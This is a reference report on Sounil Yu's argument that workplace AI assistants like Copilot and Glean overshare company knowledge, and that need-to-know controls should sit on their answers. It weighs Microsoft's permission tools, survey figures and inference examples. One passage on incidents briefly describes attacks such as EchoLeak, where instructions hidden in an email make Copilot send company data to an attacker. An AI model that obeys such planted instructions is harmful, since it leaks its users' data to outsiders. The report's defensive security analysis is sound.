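# Sounil Yu's case for need-to-know controls on workplace AI assistants

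## Who Sounil Yu is and what he means by oversharing

Workplace AI assistants answer employees' questions using their company's documents, emails and chats. Two of the best known are Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's office software, and Glean, which searches across the applications a company uses. Sounil Yu, a security researcher and co-founder of the startup Knostic, argues that these assistants tell employees things they should not learn, even when they follow all file permissions. His company calls this oversharing. He proposes need-to-know controls, under which a person should learn something only if their work requires it, regardless of which files they are allowed to open.

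In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a human resources manager drafts a layoff plan in a spreadsheet and saves it to a team site that everyone in the company can open. Nobody notices, because nobody outside HR has a reason to visit the site. Some weeks later, an engineer asks the assistant whether any changes are coming to her department. The assistant finds the spreadsheet and replies that the company plans to cut eleven jobs there in March. The engineer did nothing improper, and the assistant used only information she already had access to.

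Lawyers and reporters have described the same pattern. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a US law firm, warned that many organizations rely on "security by obscurity", so Copilot could bring up sensitive files that users could already open but would never have come across. In November 2024 Business Insider, as quoted on Slashdot, reported that some IT departments had chosen "allow all" for their HR software to avoid selecting users one by one. This had done little harm while ordinary employees had no tool for finding the documents.

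### How an assistant answers from company files

The process starts with an index of the company's content, built before anyone asks a question. Copilot uses what Microsoft calls a semantic index, which matches meaning as well as exact words, so the engineer's question about "changes" can lead to a file whose title mentions only a workforce reduction. Glean fills its index through connectors, small programs that bring in content from other applications. According to *Permissions*, Glean's guide for developers, each connector must also supply a list of who may see each document at its source. In the guide, Glean warns developers never to index sensitive content with an allow-all list "for now".

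Those lists are a form of access control, meaning rules for which people or programs may open which files, sites or records. When a user asks a question, the system searches only the content that user may already open, a step called permission trimming. Glean applies the lists at the time of the query, and Microsoft tells users that Copilot can refer only to work content they are already authorized to see.

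In the next step, retrieval, the system picks the most relevant permitted material and attaches it to the user's question as background. A language model then writes the reply, a stage Microsoft describes as "natural phrasing".

The permission check therefore tests only whether this user may access this document. It does not depend on the engineer's job or her reason for asking, and it does not cover what the model then writes. In *How does Glean keep sensitive data secure while still using AI?*, Gupta (2026) assures readers that Glean works within a company's existing access controls. That can be entirely true without answering Yu's complaint, because his argument does not depend on the permissions failing.

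Companies have two other established defenses. One is least privilege, the principle that each account gets only the access its tasks require. Microsoft recommends a version it calls "just enough access," in which administrators look for sites that are open too widely, restrict them, interview users to check that they can still do their work, and then run test searches in different internal roles to see what turns up.

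The other defense is the sensitivity label, a tag such as "confidential" that tells software how a document may be used. A label can keep Copilot away from a file that the user herself may open. A bug in 2026 showed how this differs from a permission. As ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* recounts, Copilot Chat was drawing on emails labeled confidential in people's own drafts and sent items. Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to anything they were not already authorized to see. That was correct as far as permissions went, but the labels existed to keep the assistant out, and they had failed to. Labels also depend on software that honors them. When Microsoft put the same prompt to Copilot and several other AI tools, a policy on a labeled SharePoint file stopped Copilot while the other tools read the file anyway. (This is a vendor's comparison of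 its own product with rivals.)

### Three kinds of oversharing

The word "oversharing" has two meanings, and some of the disagreement about Yu's argument comes from mixing them up. Microsoft uses it to mean that employees have access to more information than their roles require. By that definition, the layoff plan was overshared from the day the manager saved it, even if no one ever asked about it. Knostic defines oversharing as unintentional exposure, through AI, that gets around fixed permissions, so it happens when the assistant answers. From here on, this report uses the second meaning, in which an assistant gives a user information that the user should not have, though no permission was broken.

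Even so, the term covers cases with different causes. The three kinds below are this reference's own division, not Yu's or Microsoft's.

(a) *The permission is a mistake.* This is the engineer's case, because the company never meant her to be able to open the plan. Microsoft's list of common causes consists of such errors: sites open to the whole organization, sharing links that default to "everyone", and files whose permissions no longer match those of the site that holds them. Someone can fix the error, and permission trimming will then keep the plan out of the engineer's answers.

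(b) *The permission is deliberate, but this person has no need for the content.* Suppose the company lets a facilities planner open the same layoff plan so he can work out how many desks each building will lose. He asks the assistant whether a friend in marketing is on the list. The company gave him access on purpose, and he couldn't do his job without it, but the job doesn't require him to know whether his friend is listed. The company could move the names to a separate file, so whether a permission is deliberate or careless depends partly on how finely a company is willing to divide its documents.

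(c) *The sensitive fact is in no single file.* Now suppose HR has properly restricted access to the plan. The engineer can still open a notice that the lease on her floor ends in March, a recruiting page that no longer lists vacancies in her department, and a shared calendar with a booking for a firm that helps dismissed staff find work. Each is harmless alone, but an assistant that retrieves all three can infer that layoffs are likely, and no single permission change would prevent that.

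Knostic's own examples span these kinds. In the company's launch press release, which Dark Reading carried as *Knostic Raises $3.3M for Enterprise GenAI Access Control* (2024), chief executive Gadi Evron listed a misfiled payroll spreadsheet, a presenter's sensitive comment left in a template, and secrets inferred from content the user may legitimately open. The spreadsheet is a mistaken permission, and the secrets are a case of inference. The template is harder to classify. It is closest to (b), because a company wants everyone to open its template but nobody who uses it needs the comment, although the comment itself is there by accident.

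Much of the trouble that outside observers have described is of kind (a), including the "allow all" HR software. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, passed on another example from an executive at Securiti, a data governance firm that sells a product for the problem. The executive said that assistants at large companies were summarizing material that people "technically have access to but shouldn't". Willison called this a fault of AI systems "working exactly as advertised", and noted that companies had the same worry two decades earlier, when they installed Google's search appliance on their internal networks. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* concludes that administrators should fix site ownership and broad access before they turn to edge cases.

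The advice to tidy up permissions is hard to fault when the permissions are mistaken, and it needs no new category of control. Yu's case for a new category has to rest on deliberate permissions and on inference, where tidying up permissions does not solve the problem.

### Yu's career and his interest in the argument

Yu was chief security scientist at Bank of America, where, according to George Mason University's National Security Institute, he led a security innovation team. He is best known for the Cyber Defense Matrix, a grid that sorts security products by the job they do, from identifying a company's assets to recovering after an attack, so that gaps in the market show up as empty cells. After a year as a resident adviser at the venture capital firm YL Ventures, he joined the security company JupiterOne in 2021 as its chief information security officer. Yu explained in *I didn't want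 to be a CISO* (2021) that he wanted to turn his "slideware into software". He had used the matrix at YL Ventures to look for promising investments, and he reported that it found gaps, though it would take some years to learn whether they were good investments.

Yu and Evron founded Knostic in late 2023, with Evron as chief executive and Yu as chief technology officer. Kovacs reported the company's first $3.3 million of funding in April 2024, in *Knostic Emerges From Stealth With Enterprise Gen-AI Access Controls*. Knostic raised another $11 million in March 2025, and by that June Virginia Business' *Knostic raises $16m to secure generative AI data* (2025) put the total at $19 million and the staff at about 30.

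Yu therefore has a direct commercial interest in the claim that ordinary permissions are not enough, because his company sells the control he says is missing. He has been open about the connection. In the launch press release, he compared Copilot and Glean to a racing engine and said of Knostic, "We are the brakes." His interest does not make the argument wrong, but it affects how much readers can rely on the press coverage. News reports confirm when Knostic began and how much it raised, but they mostly repeat the founders' account of the problem. For example, SecurityWeek's *Knostic Secures $11 Million to Rein in Enterprise AI Data Leakage, Oversharing* quotes Evron saying that these tools "just can't keep a secret", a line Yu also gave to Virginia Business.

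### How the argument took shape

Yu spoke publicly about other aspects of language models before Knostic existed. In August 2023, while still at JupiterOne, he gave a talk at BSidesLV, a security conference in Las Vegas. The abstract of Yu's *From LLM Obstacles to Open Doors* (2023) describes a talk on three concerns about generative AI and three matching opportunities, and does not mention need-to-know or oversharing.

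A talk he gave that November has the same structure and may be a later version. By then he was at a startup he declined to name, and he told the audience that he did not consider himself a true expert on AI. In the transcript, published by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, he played down the data leak that worried many companies at the time. Amazon's lawyers had told staff to stop giving ChatGPT proprietary material because some of its output resembled the company's own. Yu answered that an organization whose secrets ChatGPT could reproduce was "not very creative", and that what one customer types in does not become available to another. He accepted that OpenAI, as an outside supplier, posed some risk. He advised security chiefs to treat intellectual property as a finance chief treats money, governing how people spend it but allowing petty cash, such as small snippets of code.

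He reached the idea that became Knostic's only near the end. He showed the DIKW pyramid, a model that stacks data, information, knowledge and wisdom, and invited the audience to attach the words that usually follow "data" to "knowledge" instead. One result was "knowledge security", which he suggested might be the responsibility of a future chief knowledge officer. He did not define the term or give an example of an assistant revealing too much to an employee.

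Yu could consistently shrug off the ChatGPT leak and later worry about oversharing, because the leak involved data leaving the company, while oversharing happens between colleagues. His remarks on secrecy inside the company are harder to reconcile with what followed. Using the sociologist Ron Westrum's typology of workplace cultures, he praised the "generative" organization, where people share knowledge openly, and predicted that some executives would feel threatened by it and insist on tight constraints. Within months he was selling a product that restricts what employees can learn from one another's data. His defenders could answer that a company able to hold back its few sensitive facts can share the rest more freely, and Knostic has pitched its product in roughly those terms.

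The link to need-to-know appears in slides that Yu prepared in February 2024 for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Yu's *The Limits of Data Security in the Age of LLMs* bases data security on specific files and sites, information security on patterns and tags, and knowledge security on need-to-know. He wrote that the first two kinds of controls "will fail in the age of LLMs". The slides still do not use the word "oversharing".

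The term "oversharing" arrived with Knostic's public launch in April 2024. In *Knostic is RSA Conference Launch Pad Finalist*, Evron promised to end "LLM oversharing" and illustrated it with an intern who gets the same answer about layoffs as the chief executive. He wrote that the company had started five months earlier, which was about the time of Yu's November talk, and that the two founders had reached a "conceptual breakthrough" while using mental models to think through AI's effect on companies. By this account, the argument started from a gap in a framework, like the gaps Yu's matrix was meant to reveal, and not from a particular incident. The post mentions ten design partners and two trial deployments but gives no figure for how often an assistant had overshared.

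In March 2025, Yu told SiliconANGLE (2025) that traditional access controls can only allow or deny access, whereas a need-to-know policy can tailor an answer to the person asking. That May, he appeared on a podcast episode sponsored by Knostic, Security You Should Know's *Stopping AI Oversharing with Knostic*, where he also discussed undersharing, which occurs when an assistant withholds information that a user needs for their work. Knostic has since moved into related markets. By late 2025 it was publishing research on the security of AI coding tools, and when the analyst firm CB Insights put it on a list of promising startups in May 2026, Evron's statement in GlobeNewswire's *Knostic Named to the 2026 CB Insights’ List* (2026) was about keeping AI agents secure.

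## Why Yu thinks file permissions are not enough

Yu laid out his argument in a keynote speech in December 2024, using a diagram from the slides he had prepared for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) ten months earlier. He did not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. An AI assistant makes everything a user may open easy to find.
2. Permissions and sensitivity labels act on data and information.
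3. An assistant produces knowledge, which can reveal more than any single file behind it.
4. Tighter controls on data and information make the assistant less useful as well as less harmful.
5. So the control belongs on knowledge, that is, on what the assistant tells each person.

Hardly anyone disputes that assistants make files easier to find. Yu and Microsoft disagree mainly about whether restricting files would protect a company enough, and what that would cost.

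### The flattened knowledge space

On a "flat" computer network, nothing separates one machine from the next, so an intruder who reaches one can reach them all. Yu told his audience that an assistant used for company search will "flatten your knowledge space" in a similar way. The assistant makes project updates and meeting notes easy to find, along with material that could hurt the company.

Microsoft agrees, writing in an account of how it uses AI in its own business that security through obscurity "doesn't cut it" once Copilot can search all of a company's data. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes an explanation from Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a startup that sells controls for AI agents. Bargury said the people who built permission systems assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans", but software does not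 get tired or frustrated.

The problem is older than language models. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025), Delve, an earlier Microsoft app, caused an upheaval by showing people sensitive documents, and careless permissions were to blame then too. Copilot is just better at surfacing such documents. This part of Yu's argument is sound, but it supports fixing permissions as much as it supports a new kind of control.

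### What the pyramid does in the argument

Yu's distinction between data, information and knowledge comes from the DIKW pyramid. In the ITU slides, Yu put raw data, such as the contents of a database, at the bottom. Information comes next and answers "what" questions, with Google and SharePoint as his examples. He placed ChatGPT and Copilot at the knowledge level, which answers "how". Wisdom, at the top, answers "why" and belongs to humans. In the layoff case, the number 11 in a spreadsheet cell is data. It becomes information when a heading shows that it refers to eleven jobs in one department. Working out from scattered documents that the department is about to shrink would be knowledge.

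In the keynote, Yu used the pyramid to extend familiar problems from data to knowledge. Data quality became knowledge quality, which he identified with hallucinations, the false statements that models output as fact. He argued that a company can reuse the staff roles and procedures it built for data, but that its technical controls fail at the knowledge level.

His evidence for that failure was Graph Search, a Facebook feature that let people search for things they had in common with friends, such as favorite restaurants. Yu said that it also exposed friends' sexual orientation and voting patterns, and that no technical control on the data could affect what people inferred. He dated it to "about 15, 20 years ago", but Facebook announced it in January 2013, a little under twelve years before the speech.

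The way Graph Search worked weakens the analogy, though the wrong date does not. Graph Search returned only what the searcher could already see, and much of that was profile entries and "likes" that users could hide. If someone hid her orientation on her profile, that entry no longer appeared in the results. Graph Search is therefore a good example of search making permitted content easy to find, but it is an example of inference only where people guessed a trait from something else, such as the pages a friend had liked.

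The pyramid illustrates Yu's argument but does not prove it, and its layers are loosely defined. The ITU slides put SharePoint on the information layer, yet they classify controls on particular sites and files as data security, even though SharePoint permissions work that way. Not everything Copilot returns is knowledge in Yu's sense, either. The engineer's answer about eleven jobs came from one spreadsheet, and a permission on that spreadsheet would have stopped it. Yu's claim that permissions and labels act only on the lower layers is stronger. They determine which documents an assistant may use, but do not affect what it concludes from those documents. He seemed aware of the limits of his diagrams, and reminded the audience of the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

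### Inferring layoffs from permitted documents

Yu's case is strongest on inference. In *AI Discretion*, an article on Knostic's website, Milovanovic gives the example of recurring HR meetings, reduced equipment orders and updated floor plans. None of them looks sensitive, but together they can signal layoffs.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the engineer's company has restricted the layoff plan properly, and someone with no other information would put the chance of layoffs in her department at 5%. The assistant then finds three documents she has permission to open. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that document would be if layoffs were coming than if they were not. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn.

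| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of layoffs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Recruiting page lists no vacancies in her department | 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Calendar shows a booking for a firm that helps dismissed staff | 4 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| Lease on her floor ends in March | 2 | 24 to 19 | 56% |

The assistant's estimate has risen from 5% to above 50% without it opening a restricted file. If the company hides the calendar booking, the most informative of the three documents, the estimate still reaches 24%. To bring it back to 5%, the company would have to hide all three, including a lease notice that people on that floor need to plan.

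The multiplication works only if the clues are independent of one another, given whether layoffs are coming. Often they won't be. For example, a plan to move the department to another city would explain both the lease and the missing vacancies. If the combined ratio for those two clues were 3 instead of 6, the final figure would be 39%.

Even at 56%, the assistant would be wrong almost half the time and might start a false rumor. Yu did not say in the keynote how confident a guess must be before it counts as a disclosure. The arithmetic shows only that such inference is possible. Milovanovic reports no test in which an assistant drew such a conclusion from real company files. One of the article's layoff examples involves a folder of planning documents that the user can simply open.

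### The case for fixing permissions

Many administrators see no need for a new category of control, because they think an AI assistant only reveals existing mistakes. Petri describes preparing for Copilot as "a permissions, ownership, and data lifecycle project" that companies had put off for years. For instance, employees who change jobs keep their old access "for a while", and the IT department loses track.

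When Knostic started, Microsoft offered less help with such mistakes. Gartner's *Go Beyond Baseline Microsoft 365 GenAI Controls to Secure Copilot* (2024) judged that Microsoft's own controls did not address many generative AI risks, and recommended guardrails from other vendors. By September 2026, Redmond's *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (2026) called the technical landscape "very different".

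Most of the current tools belong to two products. SharePoint Advanced Management, which comes with Copilot, reports who can open each site and prompts site owners to review the list. Its Restricted Access Control lets an administrator limit a site to one group, overriding any earlier permissions or links. Restricted Content Discovery leaves permissions unchanged but keeps a site's files out of Copilot and company-wide search.

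The other product, Purview, scans for sensitive files and enforces rules about them. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, describes a default weekly scan of a company's 100 most active sites and a rule that stops Copilot from using files with a chosen label. Administrators can also block prompts that contain sensitive data. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes another control, expected in January 2027, that would keep files Purview has classified as sensitive out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork tool even if nobody has labeled them.

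Microsoft arranges these tools in a staged plan. In Minasyan's version, a company can start with a pilot for some users and up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. It then extends Copilot to everyone while fixing permissions, and continues monitoring afterwards. Ke and Minasyan (2026), in *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, emphasize containment more. Administrators identify high-risk sites and shield them from Copilot before correcting access. Next, they set secure defaults so that new sites do not repeat the problem, and address AI regulations.

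Microsoft acknowledges that SharePoint's sharing settings start at the most permissive option. Access reviews are also hard to sustain. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 279 IT and security decision-makers for *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) and found that 63% of organizations put off or limited access reviews because they took too long.

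These tools can deal with mistaken permissions if a company does the work, but they help much less when the company granted access on purpose. The facilities planner, for example, needs the layoff plan to count desks but doesn't need the names in it. If an administrator restricts the site, the planner cannot do his job. If she applies Restricted Content Discovery instead, he can still open the plan, but Copilot can no longer find it to help him count. Moving the names to a separate file would work if someone thought to do it before he asked Copilot. To prevent Copilot from inferring sensitive information, an administrator would have to recognize that a lease notice is sensitive, and a scan for confidential content is unlikely to flag one.

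Microsoft and Yu differ more in their methods than in their aims. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* says that tightening permissions should ensure that Copilot shows people only content they "genuinely need for their work", which is very nearly Yu's own standard. Knostic also works on permissions, and advertises an assessment of which ones a customer should change.

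### What restricting files costs

Yu said that fixing permissions and classifying information amounts to "squeezing this bottom part of this pyramid". When the base narrows, everything above it narrows too, and the language model becomes less valuable.

Microsoft's documentation partly supports Yu's argument. *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery leaves Copilot with less material and leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results". *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026), an independent guide for administrators from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, recommends restricting access first but agrees that too little access removes much of Copilot's value.

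These warnings are about tools that hide content regardless of who needs it. Restricted Content Discovery hides the layoff plan from the engineer's Copilot searches, and also from those of HR staff who work on the plan but do not own the file. The owner can still find it, and until recently so could anyone who had just viewed, edited or shared it. *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that Microsoft began closing that gap in the summer of 2026. The change makes the control stricter and probably a little less convenient for people who work with those files, though they can still open a document and ask Copilot to summarize it. An older tool was even less selective, limiting company-wide search to up to 100 approved sites. Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (2024, updated July 2026) reports that Microsoft will retire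 the tool by the end of January 2027.

An ordinary permission is more precise. If HR removes the engineer's access to the layoff plan and keeps its own, Copilot can still use everything she needs for her work, and HR is unaffected. The pyramid doesn't show this because it has one base for the whole company, whereas each employee's assistant draws on a different set of files. Removing unneeded access can even help. Ke and Minasyan list better answers among the benefits of a clean-up, although they mostly mean cleaning up outdated and ownerless files, which would not include a current payroll spreadsheet.

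Removing access does have a drawback when nobody knows who needs what. Microsoft concedes that revoking broad permissions may affect people who rely on them. The drawback is also hard to avoid when the concern is what an assistant can infer, because the only documents left to hide are useful ones. The trade-off Yu describes is therefore weak for mistaken permissions, which cause most of the reported trouble, and much stronger for the cases that permissions handle badly.

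Yu's conclusion also assumes that a control must sit on the same layer as the problem. He told the audience, "We need knowledge-centric controls for a knowledge-centric problem," but a company can protect the knowledge in a recipe by locking the paper in a safe. He is also inconsistent about how strong his claim is. On one slide he says lower-layer controls fail, and on the next he calls anything but knowledge-centric controls "suboptimal". To show that the control belongs on the assistant's answer, he would have to show that a system can judge each person's needs well enough to withhold the harmful part and keep the useful part.

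### The claim that 70% of companies stall

Knostic's figure for the size of the problem also comes from Yu. Milovanovic writes that, according to Yu, 70% of enterprises stall in their deployments of Copilot and other AI because of oversharing. The article cites no study, but it refers to an interview on the Down the Security Rabbit Hole podcast, which it calls "AI Discretion and the Oversharing Problem" and dates to March 13, 2025.

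Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast lists its episode with Yu under a different title, *Can We Teach Machines Discretion?*, and the published notes don't include the 70% figure. Paul's Security Weekly did release another interview with Yu on March 13, *AI Is Oversharing and Leaking Data* (2025), so the article may have confused the two. Yu may well have said 70% in one of them, but the number would still have no source.

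The closest published figure comes from CoreView's July 2026 survey, in which 66% of enterprises had delayed or canceled Copilot over fears that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. The survey came out more than a year after the interviews, so Yu cannot have taken his number from it. The figure also combines short delays with cancellations. CoreView sells a tool for cleaning up SharePoint, and 86% of its respondents were in the United States.

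Gartner's earlier research confirms that companies were moving slowly. Goss, Cain and Roth (2024), in *Copilot for Microsoft 365*, found that 60% of respondents were running pilots, while only 6% had finished one and were moving to a large-scale deployment. They named oversharing and security as significant concerns. But a company running a pilot has not necessarily stalled, and companies also hold back for other reasons. Gartner's *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reported that employees found value in the tool while "tangible business impact" remained elusive. In Forrester's *The Copilot Reality Check*, an Australian bank ran pilots to assess adoption and cost as well as data readiness.

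No study found for this report supports the 70% figure, and later sales make it doubtful that the figure still holds. Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats in the second quarter of its 2026 fiscal year and more than 30 million two quarters later. Redmond puts the latest total at about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's installed base, so many customers may still be hesitant. Microsoft accepts that oversharing slows some of them down. In *Copilot Oversharing Guidance Community Call*, an invitation to its sales partners, it also promised that its staged plan sometimes allows full deployment in two to four weeks.

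Other statistics measure how much an assistant could reach. Petri cites research by Concentric AI, a data security vendor, which found that 16% of business-critical data was overshared in the average Microsoft 365 environment. TechRadar's headline, *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization*, uses another of the vendor's figures. Yu's argument is about assistants giving employees information they should not have, and neither figure measures how often that happens.

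### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent story is a fictional TikTok sketch that Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted on December 1, 2026. In it, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot consults a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her role ends in February. Bargury told John that his company, Zenity, had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees, but he named none, and Zenity sells protection against such cases. He also described the employees as people who "should not have had that access", which suggests that the permissions were mistaken. A complaint from November 2024 suggests the same problem. In Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, a Microsoft employee said that an ordinary worker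 could suddenly "see the CEO's emails".

In the best-documented case, a Copilot Chat bug involving confidential emails, labels failed but permissions held. Customers began reporting the bug on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft started to roll out a fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Copilot ignored both the labels and a policy meant to enforce them. The emails came from the user's own mailbox, so this was not really a case of one employee learning another's secret.

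In a third group of incidents, defenses against outside attackers failed. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker hide instructions in an ordinary email and make Copilot send out company data. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw that could have allowed theft with one click. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods that December. A need-to-know rule would do little against such attacks, because the assistant is working for a user who may need everything it finds.

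None of these reports describes an employee who inferred a secret, or who used deliberately granted access to learn something her job did not require. Companies have little reason to publicize either kind of case, and an employee who guesses correctly about layoffs has broken no rule, so there is nothing to investigate.

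## How need-to-know differs from permission to open a file

The term need-to-know comes from government secrecy rules. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, usually called having a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a determination that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function.

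A clearance is a judgment about a person, while need-to-know depends on whether that person needs a particular piece of information for a specific task. A fully cleared analyst who studies one country's navy is therefore not entitled to read about another's.

The order defines "access" as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge", which includes learning something in conversation as well as opening a file. That breadth supports Yu's argument, but the word "opportunity" supports Microsoft's, because it means the engineer had access to the layoff plan before she asked about it. The order also requires officials who restate classified information in a new form to mark the result to match its source, so government controls on summaries long predate software that writes them.

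Under a second definition in *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "an authorized holder" of information decides whether someone else needs it. The US Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know* guidance tells holders to ask enough questions to judge the need, and tells the person asking to justify it. According to the guidance, this is difficult because it "conflicts with our natural desire to be friendly and helpful". Companies buy AI assistants for their helpfulness, and users do not have to justify the questions they ask them.

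### Is it a new principle?

Need-to-know is close to least privilege, and some organizations treat them as the same thing. Algonquin College (2026), for instance, tells its staff that one is "also known as" the other. But the definition in NIST's *least privilege* covers programs as well as people, and privileges include the power to change or delete things. A backup program needs permission to copy every file in the company, but nobody learns anything when it does. The facilities planner has only the file access his job requires, but he can still learn whether his friend is on the layoff list.

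Role-based and attribute-based access control are ways of writing permissions, while least privilege and need-to-know are standards for judging whether those permissions are right. In a role-based system, a company defines roles that determine what their members can open, according to IBM's *What is role-based access control (RBAC)?* Ping Identity describes an attribute-based system as one that grants or denies access based on the user's attributes, which might include department or location.

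In *Know your Access Controls*, Milovanovic complains that role-based control is "blind to purpose". A company could create a separate role for every combination of circumstances, but ten yes-or-no conditions would split one role into as many as 1,024. Knostic prefers what it calls persona-based control, which adds the user's task and intent. For example, a manager could open payroll data only while doing a performance review, during business hours and on a secure device. This is attribute-based control with purpose as one of the attributes. A company using it still has to find out the user's purpose, and Milovanovic accepts that defining the attributes takes careful work with managers.

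Knostic has been inconsistent about how new its principle is. When Evron launched the company, he contrasted its approach with "age-old data-based least-privilege". On its product page *Real-Time Knowledge Controls*, however, the company promises to "enforce least-privilege at AI speed", and the episode description for Resilient Cyber's interview with Yu, *The Intersection of AI and Need-to-Know* (2025), calls need-to-know itself an "age-old concept". The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder described a related idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they defined a "prescript" as a rule that allows for human judgment about the need for access.

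The product page's account is the most accurate. Need-to-know is least privilege applied to what a person learns. Yu extends this old principle to answers a model has just written, for which nobody could have set permissions in advance. The extension is useful, and it matters most for inference.

### Contextual integrity

Privacy scholars use a different test for whether information has gone where it should. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to her doctor but not to her employer. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

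When the planner asks about his friend, the friend is the subject and the planner is the recipient. The information is her place on a layoff list, which HR shared on the condition that he use it to count desks. An answer would break that condition. Need-to-know gives the same result here, but it presumes that information should be withheld, while Nissenbaum sees "no presumption in favor of hoarding" it. Her theory lets colleagues tell one another about a new baby although nobody's job requires it, which a strict need-to-know rule would forbid. Her theory is also about personal information, so it offers little guidance on revenue figures or merger plans.

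Nissenbaum also takes inference seriously. She retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Another man then greets the priest and says he was that first person. Neither has called the man a murderer, but anyone who hears both remarks can infer it. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original facts are enough to govern what someone infers from them. She raises the same problem as Yu without using his pyramid, and she doubts that knowledge belongs on a scale with data, because it "describes a person's state of mind".

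### The Black Hat demonstration

Yu showed how need-to-know might work in an assistant at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, where Knostic won a competition for startups. According to Dark Reading's *Knostic Wins 2024 Black Hat Startup Spotlight Competition* (2024), he used a mock interface in which someone in HR asked an internal chatbot about quarterly sales revenue. The answer left out the figure but outlined which departments had contributed most to profitability. When the chief executive asked the same question, the chatbot gave the dollar amount. "What differentiates the two is need to know," Yu told the audience. (The better-known version with an intern in place of the HR employee comes from Evron's launch post that April.)

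The article explains the difference by saying that the chief executive "has higher clearance", but the government rule treats clearance and need-to-know as separate. The demonstration made the two easy to confuse because it identified each user by position without specifying what they were working on. An HR manager calculating a bonus pool tied to revenue, for example, would need the revenue figure. The demonstration also used a mock interface, which shows what the product should do but not how often its decisions would be correct.

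Another Knostic executive, Jonathan Braverman, gave a softer version of the argument that month. In Globes' *AI access control co Knostic wins Black Hat startup award* (2024), he said that a finance manager and a marketing manager who ask for the same sales forecast need different answers, because one looks at profit and the other at the customer. His example is about relevance, since either manager might be entitled to see the other's answer.

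In March 2025, Yu cited this flexibility to contrast need-to-know policies with allow-or-deny permissions. Need-to-know policies let answers "be reshaped to fit within the user's own business context", he said in SiliconANGLE's *Knostic raises $11M to strengthen enterprise AI security with need-to-know access controls* (2025). The contrast is fair for a SharePoint file, which a user can either open or not, but databases can already hide single columns, and officials release documents with passages blacked out. The flexibility also comes from the language model rather than from need-to-know, which still allows or denies each fact. In the demonstration, the HR employee could see the departments but not the dollar figure. The model writes a readable answer without the withheld facts, so nobody has to prepare a second version.

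### Deciding and enforcing

In an article based on one of Yu's interviews, Milovanovic separates the policy decision, which sets what a user should know, from policy enforcement, which makes the system comply. In the layoff case, the decision might be that only HR and the directors may learn of planned cuts before the announcement. Enforcement would then keep the assistant from revealing the cuts to the engineer. Milovanovic argues that most company systems handle only enforcement. SharePoint, for example, will apply a list of permitted users even if nobody has considered whether the list is right.

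Yu says assistants lack "discretion", which Milovanovic defines as the ability to decide what to share based on the user's role, intent and need-to-know as well as access rights. Discretion includes noticing what Yu calls "dancing around", when a user asks a series of probing questions without ever asking the real one.

Discretion is hard to reconcile with separating decision from enforcement. An assistant that applies HR's written rule about layoffs is only enforcing a decision, but if it must recognize for itself that a question about floor plans is really about layoffs, it is making part of the decision, and the company needs someone accountable for the result. According to the episode notes of the Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast, discretion "feels like a uniquely human concept", and Milovanovic describes machine judgment of this kind as a long-term goal.

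### Hard cases

Evron's launch post treats it as obvious that an intern who asks about an acquisition should get a more limited answer than the chief executive. But suppose the company has assigned the intern to work on the acquisition by comparing the other firm's customer list with its own. She now needs to know the target's name, though not the price. A vice president outside the deal doesn't need the name. An assistant that inferred need from rank would withhold the name from the intern and give it to the vice president. The company may still want the intern to sign a confidentiality agreement before she gets the name, as the government would.

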